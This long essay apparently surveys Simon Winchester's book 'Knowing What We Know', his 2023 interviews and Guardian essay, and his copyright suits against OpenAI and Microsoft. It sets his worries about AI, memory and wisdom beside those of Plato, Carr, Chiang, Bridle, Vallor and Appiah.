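# Simon Winchester on artificial intelligence, knowledge and wisdom

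## The question Winchester raised in "Knowing What We Know" (2023)

Simon Winchester (1944–2026) was a British-American journalist and popular historian. He studied geology at Oxford, worked as a field geologist for a mining company, and then spent thirty years as a foreign correspondent for *The Guardian* and the London *Sunday Times*, according to the New York Institute for the Humanities' *Simon Winchester (1944–2026)*. He reported on Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians dead at a march in Northern Ireland in 1972, and later on the Watergate scandal in Washington. His best-known book, *The Professor and the Madman* (1998), is about an American army surgeon, confined to an English asylum, who became one of the most prolific contributors to the Oxford English Dictionary. He followed it with a wider history of the dictionary, *The Meaning of Everything* (2003). Winchester died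 on 3 November 2026, aged 82. His publisher, Jonathan Burnham, calls him a polymath, the kind of person Winchester most admired, in Shelf Awareness' *Rediscover* (2026).

*Knowing What We Know* is Winchester's history of how people have gathered, stored and passed on knowledge, from the clay tablets of Mesopotamia to Wikipedia and artificial intelligence. He worries about where that history leads, and asks what will happen to human wisdom if machines come to remember things for people and then to think for them. In a passage that Mika Provata-Carlone quotes in her review of the book for Bookanista, he gives "the problematic future of human wisdom" as his reason for writing it.

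Harper published *Knowing What We Know* on 25 April 2023, just under five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a chatbot that replies to typed questions and requests in ordinary prose, using a large language model trained on enormous quantities of text. It is a form of generative AI, software that learns from human work to produce text or images. Christopher Summerfield reports in *These Strange New Minds* (2025) that ChatGPT drew 100 million users within eight weeks, faster growth than any earlier internet application. Winchester had done most of his writing before its release. Michael Dirda explains in his *Washington Post* review, *Simon Winchester considers the fate of humankind when machines think for us* (2023), that Winchester worked on the book in his study during the coronavirus pandemic, when he could not travel, and drew mostly on his reading.

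### How much of the book is about AI

*Knowing What We Know* contains rather little about AI, at least the generative kind. *The getting of wisdom* (2023), a review in The Spectator Australia, compares an early spiral-bound copy of the book with the finished hardback. The early copy had a short section on GPT-2, one of OpenAI's older language models. Winchester had asked it to rewrite the ending of Shelley's sonnet "Ozymandias" and got back verse with neither rhyme nor metre. He guessed that the next version might fix such "bugs". The hardback had one new paragraph, in which Winchester calls GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, "game-changing" and remarks that it could write funny jokes and limericks. He added that more "GPT magic" would no doubt have appeared by publication day, and GPT-4 was indeed out by then.

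Other reviewers give AI a larger place. Michelle Ainsworth, in Skeptic's *Known Knowns* (2024), says the book ends with the implications of ChatGPT and other new technology for the brain, and the NZ Herald's reviewer credits Winchester with keeping up in a fast-changing area. Their emphasis fits the book's direction, but while writing most of it Winchester had in mind pocket calculators, satellite navigation, search engines and Wikipedia, which all fetch or compute an answer. A chatbot can also draft an essay and recommend a course of action, which is much closer to doing our thinking for us, as he feared.

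In *Knowing What We Know* (2023), Winchester speculates that it may not be a huge step to the day when a computer proves "fully sentient", with "feelings and concerns that may not be wholly consonant with our own", a remark Harvey Freedenberg quotes in his Bookreporter review. As Provata-Carlone reads him, though, Winchester is less afraid that machines will replace or eradicate people than that people will hand over so much mental work that they end up as idiots.

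### Knowledge, wisdom and the ladder between them

The book begins with a childhood wasp sting, a painful and memorable way for Winchester to acquire what he calls "a morsel of knowledge". He then turns to Plato's dialogue *Theaetetus* and the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. By this definition, a person knows something when she believes it, it is true, and she has good reason to believe it, so a lucky guess does not count.

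Philosophers have long seen a flaw in the definition. The American philosopher Edmund Gettier illustrated it in a three-page paper with a story about two men, Smith and Jones, who apply for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. He had good reason for his belief, but it was true only by luck, and few people would call it knowledge. Adrian Tinniswood, in *Who Needs Immanuel Kant?* (2023), notes with some regret that Winchester barely mentions Gettier.

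Winchester's argument depends little on solving that problem and more on the requirement of belief. Somebody has to hold a belief, so a fact stored on a server but in nobody's mind is not yet anyone's knowledge. A society could therefore have perfect access to facts and still know rather little.

Winchester places knowledge in a hierarchy that information scientists call DIKW, for data, information, knowledge and wisdom, and usually draw as a pyramid. Raw data becomes information when properly sorted, information may give rise to knowledge, and knowledge is the foundation of wisdom. He suggests that the hierarchy owes something to T. S. Eliot's play *The Rock* (1934), in which a chorus asks what has become of the wisdom "lost in knowledge" and the knowledge "lost in information".

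One of the book's best stories shows why he cares about the upper steps. The tsunami of December 2004 killed thousands of people in the Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal. Almost all were settlers whose families had come from mainland India within the last few generations. None of the indigenous Onge, Jarawa or Sentinelese died. Their elders had taught them to run inland and uphill when the tide runs out suddenly, the sand dries and the sea changes colour. Anyone on the beach that morning could see the water going out, but the indigenous islanders also knew from memory what it meant, so they could act in the minutes available.

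Winchester uses "wisdom" to mean a mix of knowledge and experience that shows in good judgment. Walter Cummins, in a review also titled *Knowing What We Know*, quotes his description of it as "the highest state of mental acuity" to which a human being can aspire. Winchester discusses it through hard cases, such as whether it was wise to drop the atomic bombs in 1945, and through the lives of people he considers wise, Aristotle above all. He also reports that thirty experts concluded that wisdom is rare but measurable, that people can learn it and tend to gain it with age, and that no pill can supply it. Provata-Carlone writes that he overrides the experts to make his own point and turns to Aristotle and Confucius. She approves because she finds the experts' version lifeless. But this leaves Winchester with a difficulty, because anyone who fears that wisdom is declining needs some way to tell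 how much of it there is.

### From the calculator to the loss of wisdom

Dirda quotes a sentence that contains nearly all of Winchester's argument. In it, Winchester worries that having so much information so easily available will bring "a lowered need for the retention of knowledge, a lessening of thoughtfulness" and, as a result, less wisdom in society. He supports the early steps of this argument much better than the later ones.

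The question starts from an observation that nobody is likely to dispute, which is that tools take over mental work. People use calculators for arithmetic, satellite navigation instead of maps, spell-checkers for spelling, and search engines and Wikipedia instead of memory. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing a mental task to a tool or another person. Before GPS, sailors needed a sextant and some trigonometry to find their position, and Winchester describes how he stumbled through these skills in a small boat to avoid being lost at sea.

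Winchester next argues that people who can look everything up need to retain less. His evidence, in a passage quoted in Will Byrnes's reader review on the Goodreads page *Knowing What We Know*, is "digital amnesia", the tendency to forget what one has looked up online almost as soon as one has read it. Winchester describes this as widely accepted and gives the example of telephone numbers, which people used to know by heart and now never learn because they can dial by touching a name on a screen. The example shows that people stop storing what a device stores for them, but not that their memories have become worse. That would be de-skilling, the loss of an ability because a tool now does the work that kept it in practice. Someone who no longer learns phone numbers may remember everything else as well as before. Winchester nonetheless goes on to imagine a society in which there is "no absolute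 need to know or retain" anything at all, which goes far beyond what the example shows.

After this, Winchester offers less evidence and begins to ask questions. He recalls Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and the idea that people might fall in love with devices that spare them from thinking, and says that the prediction seems to have come true. He asks whether we might "then observe a lessening in our minds' tendency to thoughtfulness" and, if so, what the prospects are for wisdom. Elsewhere he states outright that "humanity's very mental existence must be considered to be at risk", but he follows this with more questions about what will become of people who have no need to know and perhaps no need to think. Kirkus Reviews' *Knowing What We Know* quotes the bluntest of them: if machines do all this for us, "what, pray, is the need for us to be?" Provata-Carlone, who admires much of the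 book, finds it frustrating that he does not always give such passages the depth they call for.

The step from remembering less to thinking less most needs an argument, because people have had this worry before. Socrates feared that writing would weaken understanding, since readers would no longer commit things to memory, and Byrnes and Cummins both see a similar fear in Winchester. Ainsworth thinks he missed another parallel. Some people in Gutenberg's time warned that mass-produced books would reduce the ability to remember vast amounts of knowledge, and she thinks they were right. This precedent supports Winchester's concern about memory, but it doesn't support his concern about wisdom and may even count against it, since the people who stopped memorising books had many more books to think about. He would have to explain why phones would weaken thought when the printing press did not.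 One possible explanation is that a reader still has to work through a printed argument, while a chatbot can supply the conclusion. But that argument is about generative AI, which arrived too late for him to discuss much in the book. Experiments can partly test it, and researchers have run them on calculators, satellite navigation and chatbots.

### The hopeful ending

Winchester spends much of the book's second half on the fear, but at the close he raises the opposite hope, as a question rather than a forecast. In a passage quoted by Bookreporter, which opens with "What if", he asks whether being excused from arithmetic, geography, spelling and memorising facts "actually frees parts of the mind". People would then have the room and leisure "to suppose, ponder, ruminate, consider, assess, wonder, contemplate, imagine, dream", and might become more patient, more considerate and wiser.

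Dirda does not believe Winchester's ending, which he calls a "somewhat desperate speculation." He traces it to Sherlock Holmes, who held in *A Study in Scarlet* that the mind, like an attic, can hold only so much. Dirda finds the hope a pretty one but thinks people are too messy and too human for a life of pure contemplation. He expects instant answers to make people lazy, just as muscles waste without exercise, but he offers no more evidence for this prediction than Winchester does for his.

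The book itself contains a better example. In 2018 an exam for eleven-year-olds in a Chinese city included this question: a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats, so how old is the captain? As Dirda retells it, one child worked out that the animals must weigh more than 5,000 kilograms. The child also knew that the captain of a boat with that much cargo must have held a licence for five years, and that nobody can apply for one before the age of 23. The captain was therefore at least 28. The child's ingenuity depended on already knowing several dull facts. A child who relied on a computer for all of them might not have thought to ask for them.

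This weakens the case for the hopeful ending, as does Winchester's own ladder, in which wisdom rests on knowledge. If knowledge is something a person holds, then people who give it up should lose wisdom too. Aristotle and the other polymaths he praises support this, since they knew an enormous amount. The hope is most plausible in a modest form, in which people give up only drudgery, such as long division or the spelling of "accommodate", and keep the knowledge they reason with. But Winchester's list includes geography as well as spelling, and he does not say where the drudgery stops.

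Dirda's other reply is that people take a "deeply human pleasure" in learning to do a difficult thing well by themselves. He cites a Chinese girl in the book who thought any amount of hard work worthwhile "because she now had the knowledge". He is answering Winchester's optimism, but his point also weakens the case for pessimism. If people like knowing things for their own sake, some of them will go on learning what they no longer need to learn, just as people still run marathons even though they have cars.

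### Whether the book has a thesis

Several reviewers doubted that the book makes a coherent case. The Spectator Australia's critic found "almost no connective tissue" between the dozens of numbered sections, each of which reads like a separate piece, and finished the book knowing a little more but "none the wiser". *The Eye of Desire and the Pilot of the Soul* (2023) says the book "lacks a strong central thesis" but recommends it as timely in the year of ChatGPT. Provata-Carlone called the result a hotchpotch. Ainsworth partly disagreed. She noticed only halfway through that the chapters progress from gathering data to wisdom, and she wished Winchester had briefly said so. The chapters do have an order, but the stories inside them rarely depend on one another, so readers have to piece together the argument about tools, memory and wisdom from passages scattered across some four hundred pages.

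Peter Sagal was more forgiving in his *New York Times* review, which is quoted in My Five Things' *Simon Winchester's latest, Knowing What We Know, releases today* (2023). He conceded that Winchester may not have made a new case for learning things, but thought the book, like his others, was itself a case for doing so.

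## The essay, interviews and talks, and the lawsuit, 2023–2026

Winchester ended his book by asking whether people relieved of dull facts might become wiser. In the months after publication he began to answer yes, at least for calculators and search engines, but he was less sure about ChatGPT.

### Interviews in spring and summer 2023

Anyone who saw only the notices for Winchester's interviews would have expected a pessimist. His publisher promoted the book with the question "are we risking our ability to think?" It appears in Professor Buzzkill's *Transmission of Knowledge* (2023), the page for a history podcast that interviewed him on 9 May, and in RNZ's *From ancient times to AI* (2023), for New Zealand radio a week later. It is also the title of Michael Shermer's interview with him, Skeptic's *Are We Risking Our Ability to Think?*

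Winchester gave a different answer in an interview broadcast on 28 May by CNN (2023). The journalist Fareed Zakaria asked him whether having every fact within reach is making people dumber, and Winchester said no, although he had thought so when he started writing. He dated "the rot" to 1967, when Jerry Merryman, an engineer at Texas Instruments, helped to invent the electronic pocket calculator. He said machines that do physical work had made people "fatter and flabbier", and he had expected machines that do mental work to cause similar damage. He then reconsidered, and suggested that the devices were perhaps "purging our brains of the stuff we don't need", such as the name of South Dakota's capital, Pierre, and its odd local pronunciation. He compared this to holding a brain under a cold tap until only the important things remain.

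Zakaria had wondered why schools still teach so many facts. Winchester replied that he could look up the atomic weight of sodium or the leading figures of the Enlightenment, and doubted that he needed to know them. He said that Socrates, Plato and Aristotle didn't know them either, yet had profound thoughts about how people should live. He cited Aristotle's idea of *eudaimonia*, which he explained as happiness won through achievement and doing the right thing. This made him "quite optimistic", but he immediately added, "About ChatGPT 4, I'm not so sure." He called it a game-changer, said it was developing very fast, and told viewers to wait for the paperback, but did not explain what worried him about it.

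He also did not discuss whether ChatGPT's answers were true. This is surprising, because he had just given Zakaria the book's definition of knowledge and said that a photograph would justify his belief that the man in front of him was Fareed Zakaria. It would have been natural to ask whether a chatbot's answer can justify a belief in the same way. The day before the broadcast, *The New York Times* had reported on a lawyer whose court filing cited decisions that ChatGPT had made up. False statements that a chatbot presents as fact are called hallucinations.

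Winchester may have discussed the reliability of machine answers elsewhere. Skeptic lists ChatGPT and "What is truth?" among the subjects he discussed with Shermer, and the host of Professor Buzzkill mentions a conversation about the supposed "knowledge" that bacon and eggs are the most energising American breakfast. But neither summary includes any comment from him on reliability. Andrew Keen's introduction to *EPISODE 1455* of Keen On America and WAMC's introduction to *Simon Winchester* (2023) describe his career and the book, but not his views on AI.

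Reliability matters to the image of the cold tap. People can safely forget the atomic weight of sodium if whatever they consult will give them the right figure. A calculator is almost never wrong, so anyone who stops doing long division loses little. People using a chatbot that sometimes gives made-up answers need to be able to spot the mistakes, and they will spot fewer if they have forgotten most of the facts they knew.

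### The Guardian essay, June 2023

Winchester made the case for optimism most fully in his June 2023 *Guardian* essay, "The big idea: Will AI make us stupid?" Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about large language models and point to precedents in Nicholas Carr's 2008 article "Is Google making us stupid?" and a long line of similar worries about other technologies.

The essay begins, as Winchester had on CNN, with the pocket calculator of 1967, and goes on to GPS, spell-checkers and Google. Winchester then restates the book's fear that minds with so little left to do will decay. But he says he is no doomsayer, and cites six ancient Greeks who had far less to know than people do today, yet thought as deeply as anyone since. If they could think well while knowing so little, people who leave facts to machines might too, and might even think better without having to remember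 them.

1967 is an odd place to start a history of mental labour-saving, since merchants had the abacus and engineers the slide rule long before then, but it suits Winchester's argument. Calculators, GPS, spell-checkers and Google each took over a task that few people miss, so the loss is easy to bear. His doubt about ChatGPT a few weeks earlier suggests that he did not count it among these tools.

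### Testing the argument from the Greeks

The argument is better than it first looks. Winchester had told Zakaria he feared that machines might remove "the possibility of wisdom from society". His six examples of people who were wise without many facts are enough to show that wisdom is still possible.

They do not support Winchester's hope that having fewer facts would make people wiser. Most people in ancient Athens knew as little as Plato did about sodium or South Dakota, but they did not produce work comparable to the *Republic*. Winchester would need to show that people who knew little thought better than people who knew a lot. In Athens the opposite was probably true, because the great philosophers were among the best-informed people of their time.

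Winchester half concedes this. His essay describes the Greeks as having nearly empty minds, but also as steeped in all the knowledge of their day. Both can be true, since someone could have mastered most of what there was to know in 350 BC and still have known fewer facts than a modern teenager. But if the Greeks thought well because their minds were empty, we should let our facts go, whereas if they thought well because they had mastered what was known, we should learn as much as we can about our own world. Aristotle certainly studied his. He dissected animals, and he and his pupils are said to have collected the constitutions of 158 states.

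Winchester's examples make this easy to miss. He told Zakaria that Aristotle didn't know the name of the senator from New York. But Aristotle did know who governed Athens, and a New Yorker who can't name her senator lacks something that an educated Athenian had. In Winchester's defence, nobody today can master everything, so everyone has to leave most of it out, and machines reduce what people lose by doing so.

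The book's ladder rests wisdom on knowledge, which already counted against his hope. On CNN he added to the problem by calling wisdom "a lot of knowledge multiplied by a lot of age". Taken literally, this means that a person whose brain has been rinsed of all knowledge has no wisdom at any age. Winchester could reply that only some knowledge counts, since surely nobody becomes less wise by forgetting Pierre.

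But good judgment requires knowledge of particular facts, as Aristotle himself pointed out. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he imagines someone who knows that light meat is easy to digest but doesn't know which meats are light. That person is less likely to make anyone healthy than someone who knows only that chicken is good for you. He thought the young could be good at geometry but not yet wise, because practical wisdom depends on particulars like this, which people learn from experience.

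A phone can tell us which meats are light, and often that is enough, but we have to realise that we need to ask. The NZ Herald's reviewer worried that technology might leave people "too ignorant to know how much we don't know", which seems a more serious danger than forgetting any one fact. People who have never heard of drug interactions, for instance, will not think to check for them.

Even if the machines free our time and attention, we may not use either for thinking. Winchester's own comparison is discouraging, since he says that labour-saving machines made our bodies flabbier. An accountant whose software does the arithmetic is more likely to be given extra clients than time to think.

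On this point, though, Winchester could have cited Aristotle in support, who says in the *Metaphysics* that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure. Few people become thinkers without leisure, though not everyone who has it does. In Athens, slaves did much of the work, which left other people free to philosophise, and Aristotle remarked in the *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Machines might now give many more people the free time that slavery gave a few Athenians. This is the most attractive version of Winchester's hope, although it depends at least as much on employers and schools as on the machines.

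ChatGPT is harder to fit into Winchester's argument, and the definition of wisdom he gave on CNN suggests why. Calculators and search engines reduce how much knowledge people keep in their heads. But by his definition wisdom also takes age, presumably because older people have spent decades making decisions and seeing the results. Someone who lets a chatbot write a difficult letter or choose between two job offers gets less of that practice as they age. The example of the Greeks isn't reassuring here, because they did their own thinking, however little they knew.

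### The Providence talk, November 2023

In November Winchester spoke about the Greeks again, at the Providence Athenaeum in Rhode Island. In *Enjoying a Feast of Knowledge With an Extraordinary Writer*, the journalist Llewellyn King (2023) reports that Winchester wondered whether we have so much information that it gets in the way of thinking, and whether the great minds of antiquity had an advantage because they inherited so little and had no earlier thinkers to constrain them. King's list includes Euclid, Archimedes, Hippocrates, Thucydides and Sophocles as well as the philosophers.

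The essay's argument against facts was that they take up room, whereas the argument here is that inherited ideas discourage new ones. But the Greeks inherited a good deal. Winchester had described to Zakaria how children at Nippur, in Mesopotamia, learned to write on tablets of river mud, and Greek astronomers later drew on Mesopotamian records. Aristotle spent about twenty years at Plato's Academy, and he often began a subject by reviewing what earlier thinkers had said about it before disagreeing with them.

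The idea may still have some merit, since a modern scholar can spend years reading before she feels entitled to an opinion. If so, generative AI, which is trained on the work of those earlier thinkers, is unlikely to solve the problem.

King does not report that Winchester said anything about AI that evening. Winchester mentioned in passing that people are losing their sense of direction. This struck King, who recalls that his wife had a sharp one until she started using Google Maps. He adds that farmers used to judge the acidity of soil by tasting it and now have to send a sample to a laboratory. Both are examples of de-skilling, but losing a sense of direction is more worrying. The laboratory is probably more accurate than the farmer's tongue, and the farmer needs the result only now and then, while a person without a sense of direction can get lost whenever their phone runs out of battery.

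Winchester talked lovingly about libraries, from that of the Assyrian king Ashurbanipal to the eccentric London Library, and King is sure that he didn't want people to become know-nothings. King also recalls a story in the book about a woman who taught children from the slums of Bangalore to read and speak English, and how they went on to succeed in many careers. That story is a better guide to what Winchester valued than his remarks about South Dakota, because the children got ahead through something they had learned.

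### The lawsuits

In December 2023 Winchester and ten other nonfiction authors, including Kai Bird and Stacy Schiff, joined a lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft that the writer Julian Sancton had filed the month before in federal court in Manhattan. They accused the companies of copying their books without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT. In April 2025 a panel of judges brought the case together with similar ones before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. That October Stein refused to dismiss the authors' claim that some of ChatGPT's output infringes their copyrights, but he did not yet decide whether training on the books was fair use.

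Winchester, Bird and other authors brought a second suit in June 2025, this time against Microsoft alone. They accused it of using a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books to train a language model called Megatron. Both cases are about copying and payment. They are weak evidence of Winchester's views on wisdom, because an author could believe that chatbots will make everyone wiser and still object to a company taking his books.

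### After 2023

There is little sign that Winchester returned to the subject of AI and the mind in his last years. His final book was *The Breath of the Gods* (2025), a history of the wind. AI does not come up in the part of his conversation with Mina Kim that KQED transcribed in *Simon Winchester Charts History and Future of the Wind*. He talked instead about two weeks without wind in the Indian Ocean and about a windless visit on his 80th birthday to Mount Washington in New Hampshire, which is famous for a wind of 231 miles an hour.

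Winchester called Aristotle "the cleverest person of all time" and credited him with explaining that wind blows because warm air rises and cooler air rushes in to take its place. "Aristotle nailed it," he said. But Aristotle got it wrong. In the *Meteorology* he denies that wind is simply moving air, and explains it as a dry vapour that the sun draws out of the earth. In 1686 Edmond Halley, who was no cleverer than Aristotle but had sailors' reports of the trade winds, came much closer to the explanation Winchester had in mind.

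The slip counts against the argument from the Greeks, because it shows a great mind making a mistake for lack of facts. It also shows the risk of relying on memory, since Winchester could have looked up what Aristotle wrote.

Scott Simon (2026) told American public radio listeners in *Perspective* that Winchester had died of a heart attack. The Shelf Awareness obituary listed thirteen of his books, but not *Knowing What We Know*.

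## How his views compare with those of other humanist critics

Other writers had the same worries before Winchester, and several have thought harder than he did about generative AI. He and the others disagree mainly about what people stand to lose. Winchester wrote mostly about facts, which most of the others consider the least important loss.

### Plato and the show of wisdom

The oldest version of the worry is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth offers King Thamus his new invention, writing, as a *pharmakon* for memory and wisdom. The Greek word can mean a remedy or a poison, and Thamus expects writing to be a poison. In the translation that The Marginalian (2013) quotes, he warns that writing "will create forgetfulness in the learners' souls", because people will rely on written marks instead of their memories.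 He adds that readers will hear of many things without learning them, and will have "the show of wisdom" without the reality.

Winchester's "digital amnesia" is Thamus's complaint about memory, applied to search engines instead of writing. He says less about Thamus's other charge, that writing gives people only the appearance of wisdom, which is arguably more serious. People know when they have forgotten a phone number, but after reading a summary of Kant they may think they understand him and see no reason to read further.

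Socrates also distrusts writing because a text cannot answer questions. A reader who doesn't follow a passage can only read the same words again. For Socrates, people know something properly when they can explain it and defend it against objections. This brings Plato closer to Winchester than Thamus's speech suggests. Plato would have worried a great deal about people forgetting the reasons for their beliefs, but hardly at all about their forgetting the capital of South Dakota. Thamus also accepts that writing can remind people of what they already know. This applied to Winchester when he said he could look up the atomic weight of sodium, since he has a geology degree and knows what an atomic weight is.

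Chatbots do answer questions, so that objection no longer applies. But they make it much easier to put on a show of wisdom. Language models "threaten to erode the skills they imitate", according to Templeton Ideas' *Plato warned us about ChatGPT*. Students used to have to read at least some of a book to seem to have understood it, but now a student can hand in a good essay on a book she has never opened, and her teacher may find out only by asking her about it.

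### Carr and the loss of attention

The American technology writer Nicholas Carr worries less about memory than about concentration. Carr (2008), in *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, complains that he used to spend hours in a long book and now gets fidgety after two or three pages. He blames a decade of reading online, where he skims "like a guy on a Jet Ski". He argues that a tool changes the mind of the person who uses it, and gives the example of Friedrich Nietzsche, who bought a typewriter when his sight was failing. A friend noticed that Nietzsche's prose had become terser, and Nietzsche agreed that "our writing equipment takes part in the forming of our thoughts". Carr thinks that web pages, with their links and advertisements, accustom people to taking in information in quick scraps.

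He admits that anecdotes prove little. His best evidence is a University College London study of computer logs from two research sites, one of them the British Library's. Visitors typically read a page or two of an article or book before moving to another, and seldom went back. But there are no such logs of how people read before the web, when plenty of scholars must have pulled a book off a shelf, glanced at two pages and put it back.

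Winchester hoped that machines might clear the mind of clutter and leave it room to ponder, but if Carr is right, that hope has a serious weakness. The journalist Clive Thompson had made a similar case to Winchester's in *Wired*, and Carr quotes his remark that the "perfect recall of silicon memory" can be a boon to thinking. Carr answers that the internet also takes up the attention it frees. Internet companies make money from clicks, so they don't want to encourage slow, concentrated thought. People who no longer memorise anything may spend the spare time scrolling, and picking up a novel may not undo the effect. In IDEAS's *With a decline in reading is our capacity to think eroding?* (2026), a Canadian radio documentary, the neuroscientist Maryanne Wolf says that the way someone reads for most of the day carries over to everything else they read, on paper or on a screen.

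Carr also doubts that a well-stocked mind is cluttered. Near the end of his essay he quotes the playwright Richard Foreman, whose ideal was a person who carried within them their own version of "the entire heritage of the West". Foreman feared that people were becoming "pancake people", spread wide and thin. His view is a difficult objection to Winchester's remarks on CNN about rinsing the brain, though Winchester, who has also written admiringly about polymaths, would probably have agreed with it at other times.

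Carr has since turned to generative AI. Nielsen (2025), in *The Myth of Automated Learning*, quotes Carr's claim, from his essay of that name, that the real threat to education is less that AI encourages cheating than that "it discourages learning". In Christianity Today's *Nicholas Carr on AI Doctors and Internet Edgelords*, Carr explains why he thinks AI differs from earlier media. Telephones and broadcasting carried what people had made. Social media companies then used software to choose what people saw, and now software makes the content as well. His example is a parent who has a machine write the toast for a child's wedding. The toast will be adequate, but the parent has missed a chance to work out what to say, and Carr thinks that people who do this often enough lose "our own ability to make sense of the world". He is happy for software to help an experienced doctor read an X-ray,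 as long as the hospital keeps the doctor. Winchester did not explain his doubt about ChatGPT, and Carr's argument offers one reason for it.

### Chiang and Bridle on trusting machine text

Winchester hardly discussed whether a chatbot's answers are true. Two other writers had taken up that question shortly before his book came out. In February 2023 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web" in *The New Yorker*. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by throwing away detail. Willison (2023) summarises Chiang's analogy as saying that ChatGPT is a "highly lossy compression algorithm" for a vast amount of information, and that it fills the gaps with grammatical prose.

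Chiang begins with a photocopier at a German construction company. Someone copied a floor plan on which three rooms had different areas, but the copy listed all three as 14.13 square metres. To save memory, the machine had stored one label and printed it three times. Blurred numbers would have warned the builders, but these were sharp. Chiang argues that hallucinations are errors of the same kind. The model has not kept every fact, so it supplies something plausible, and readers cannot tell from the wording which part is invented. He also points out that people would be less impressed if ChatGPT quoted web pages word for word. Because it paraphrases, it resembles a student who has understood the material.

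The analogy suited the models of early 2023 better than it suits today's, which can look things up, solve problems whose answers aren't on any web page, and cite their sources, though citations help only if someone follows them up.

The artist and writer James Bridle was harsher. In "The stupidity of AI", a *Guardian* essay of March 2023, they argued that ChatGPT produces sentences that sound right but have no connection to reality, and that it is dangerous to treat it as a source of knowledge. In *Interview with James Bridle*, Vermeulen later quotes Bridle calling today's AI "just statistics, mathematics". That describes how the software works but does not settle whether its answers are true, since weather forecasts are also statistics and people sensibly rely on them.

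Bridle has a better argument about control. They told Vermeulen that AI, as companies now use it, gives more power to ever fewer people, and that its role in reproducing news and academic knowledge endangers our understanding of the world. In a passage from their book *Ways of Being* that the interviewer reads aloud in *James Bridle on Modes of Intelligence*, they blame venture-funded companies for a "profit-seeking extractive" idea of intelligence.

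Winchester wrote about people who tamper with knowledge. The NZ Herald's reviewer mentions his accounts of China's erasure of the Tiananmen Square massacre, the British government's attempt to blame the victims of Bloody Sunday, and the publicity man who made bacon and eggs a popular breakfast. He could easily have asked who might do the same through a chatbot that millions of people consult. But when he talked about AI and the mind, he mostly treated the machine as a neutral assistant and asked what people would do with the time it saved them.

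By 2025 Chiang was talking less about accuracy and more about intention. Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*, records Chiang's view that art is concentrated intention, and that generative AI dilutes it by turning small inputs into big outputs. Chiang imagines a kiosk where a customer types in the plot of a book. Behind it, a librarian finds the nearest match in a vast library, changes the names and hands over the text. Chiang says the customer is not an author. He thinks the same applies to a scholar, who ought to have thought about every sentence of a paper, and he calls generative AI "absolutely an enemy of critical thinking". He accepts it for brainstorming, much as Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins and consulting the I Ching, an ancient Chinese book of divination, though Dick still had to write the novel.

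Chiang may be too strict. TWIML's *Writers* had already disputed his verdict that ChatGPT is no use to writers, and someone who rejects forty drafts and rewrites the next one has made many decisions. The kiosk comparison fits a lazy user better than a persistent one. Chiang could reply that companies sell these tools by promising to reduce effort, so they can expect many lazy users. His view is compatible with Winchester's optimism as long as the machine supplies only facts, because a novelist who looks up the atomic weight of sodium is still writing the whole novel.

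### Vallor and the exercise of judgment

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, is closest to Winchester because she also cares about wisdom above all. In *The AI Mirror* (2024) she compares AI systems to mirrors that reflect what people have already written and done, with some groups much more prominent than others. She thinks a reflection of human thought is no more a mind than the face in a bathroom mirror is a second person. She fears that people will look to AI for guidance about what to do next, and so repeat old patterns when their problems call for new approaches.

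Like Winchester, Vallor goes back to Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom by practising, much as they acquire a craft. She concludes that they can also lose it by not practising. In 2015 she was already writing about moral de-skilling, which happens when machines take over situations in which people used to exercise moral judgment. Winchester agreed that wisdom takes years to develop, but when he was hopeful he wrote as if it were already in the mind and would emerge once the facts were cleared away. If Vallor is right, free time will not make people wiser unless they spend some of it on difficult choices.

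That kind of practice can be unpleasant. In a 2018 talk replayed by IDEAS, Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor at Baylor University, says that people who genuinely reflect put themselves at risk, socially as well as intellectually. A manager who has to tell a colleague that his work is not good enough can now avoid an awkward half-hour by getting a chatbot to write the message.

People have always taken advice, and a library is also a record of past thought, so Vallor's argument depends on a difference between consulting Aristotle and consulting a chatbot. The most plausible difference is that Aristotle knew nothing about the manager and her colleague, so she has to work out for herself how his advice applies to them. A chatbot will work that out for her, and applying general advice to a particular case is most of what Aristotle meant by practical wisdom.

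### Appiah and harmless de-skilling

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, tries to separate the losses that matter from those that don't. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, an October 2025 essay in *The Atlantic*, he accepts that de-skilling happens but thinks most of it is benign in the long run. Telegraph operators lost their fluency in Morse code when the telegraph disappeared, and few people miss scrubbing laundry by hand. Sometimes a better skill replaces the old one. After spreadsheets arrived, accountants spent less time adding up columns and more on tax strategy.

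He calls de-skilling "erosive" when a basic ability wastes away and nothing makes up for it. His example is a pilot who has supervised the autopilot for thousands of hours and freezes when it fails. He is most troubled by "constitutive" de-skilling, the loss of capacities such as judgment, imagination and empathy, which he thinks make us human.

Winchester made no such distinction and put arithmetic, geography and spelling in the same list. Spelling is the easiest to give up, because a misspelt word seldom misleads anyone and bad spellers can reason well. Arithmetic is nearly as easy, and Appiah counts long division as drudgery. But he also recalls the physicist Victor Weisskopf, who told colleagues with computer printouts, "I don't think you understand the answer." People can stop doing arithmetic by hand, but they need enough feeling for numbers to notice that a £90 bill for three coffees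 must be wrong.

Map-reading is a harder case. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation for fear that an enemy might jam GPS. As Appiah says, most sailors will never need a sextant, but a few who can use one may be enough for a fleet. A society can keep many skills in reserve this way, so it hardly matters if most people never learn what Winchester struggled to learn in his small boat. But it may matter to someone walking alone on a hill in fog, who can't rely on the navy's navigators.

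A few wise people cannot keep judgment in reserve for everyone else, because everyone has to decide whom to trust and what to do with their life. Appiah expects it to be lost gradually, with shallower conversation, less appetite for ambiguity and no spectacular failure to alert anyone. His scheme therefore supports both Winchester's calm about calculators and spell-checkers and his unease about ChatGPT.

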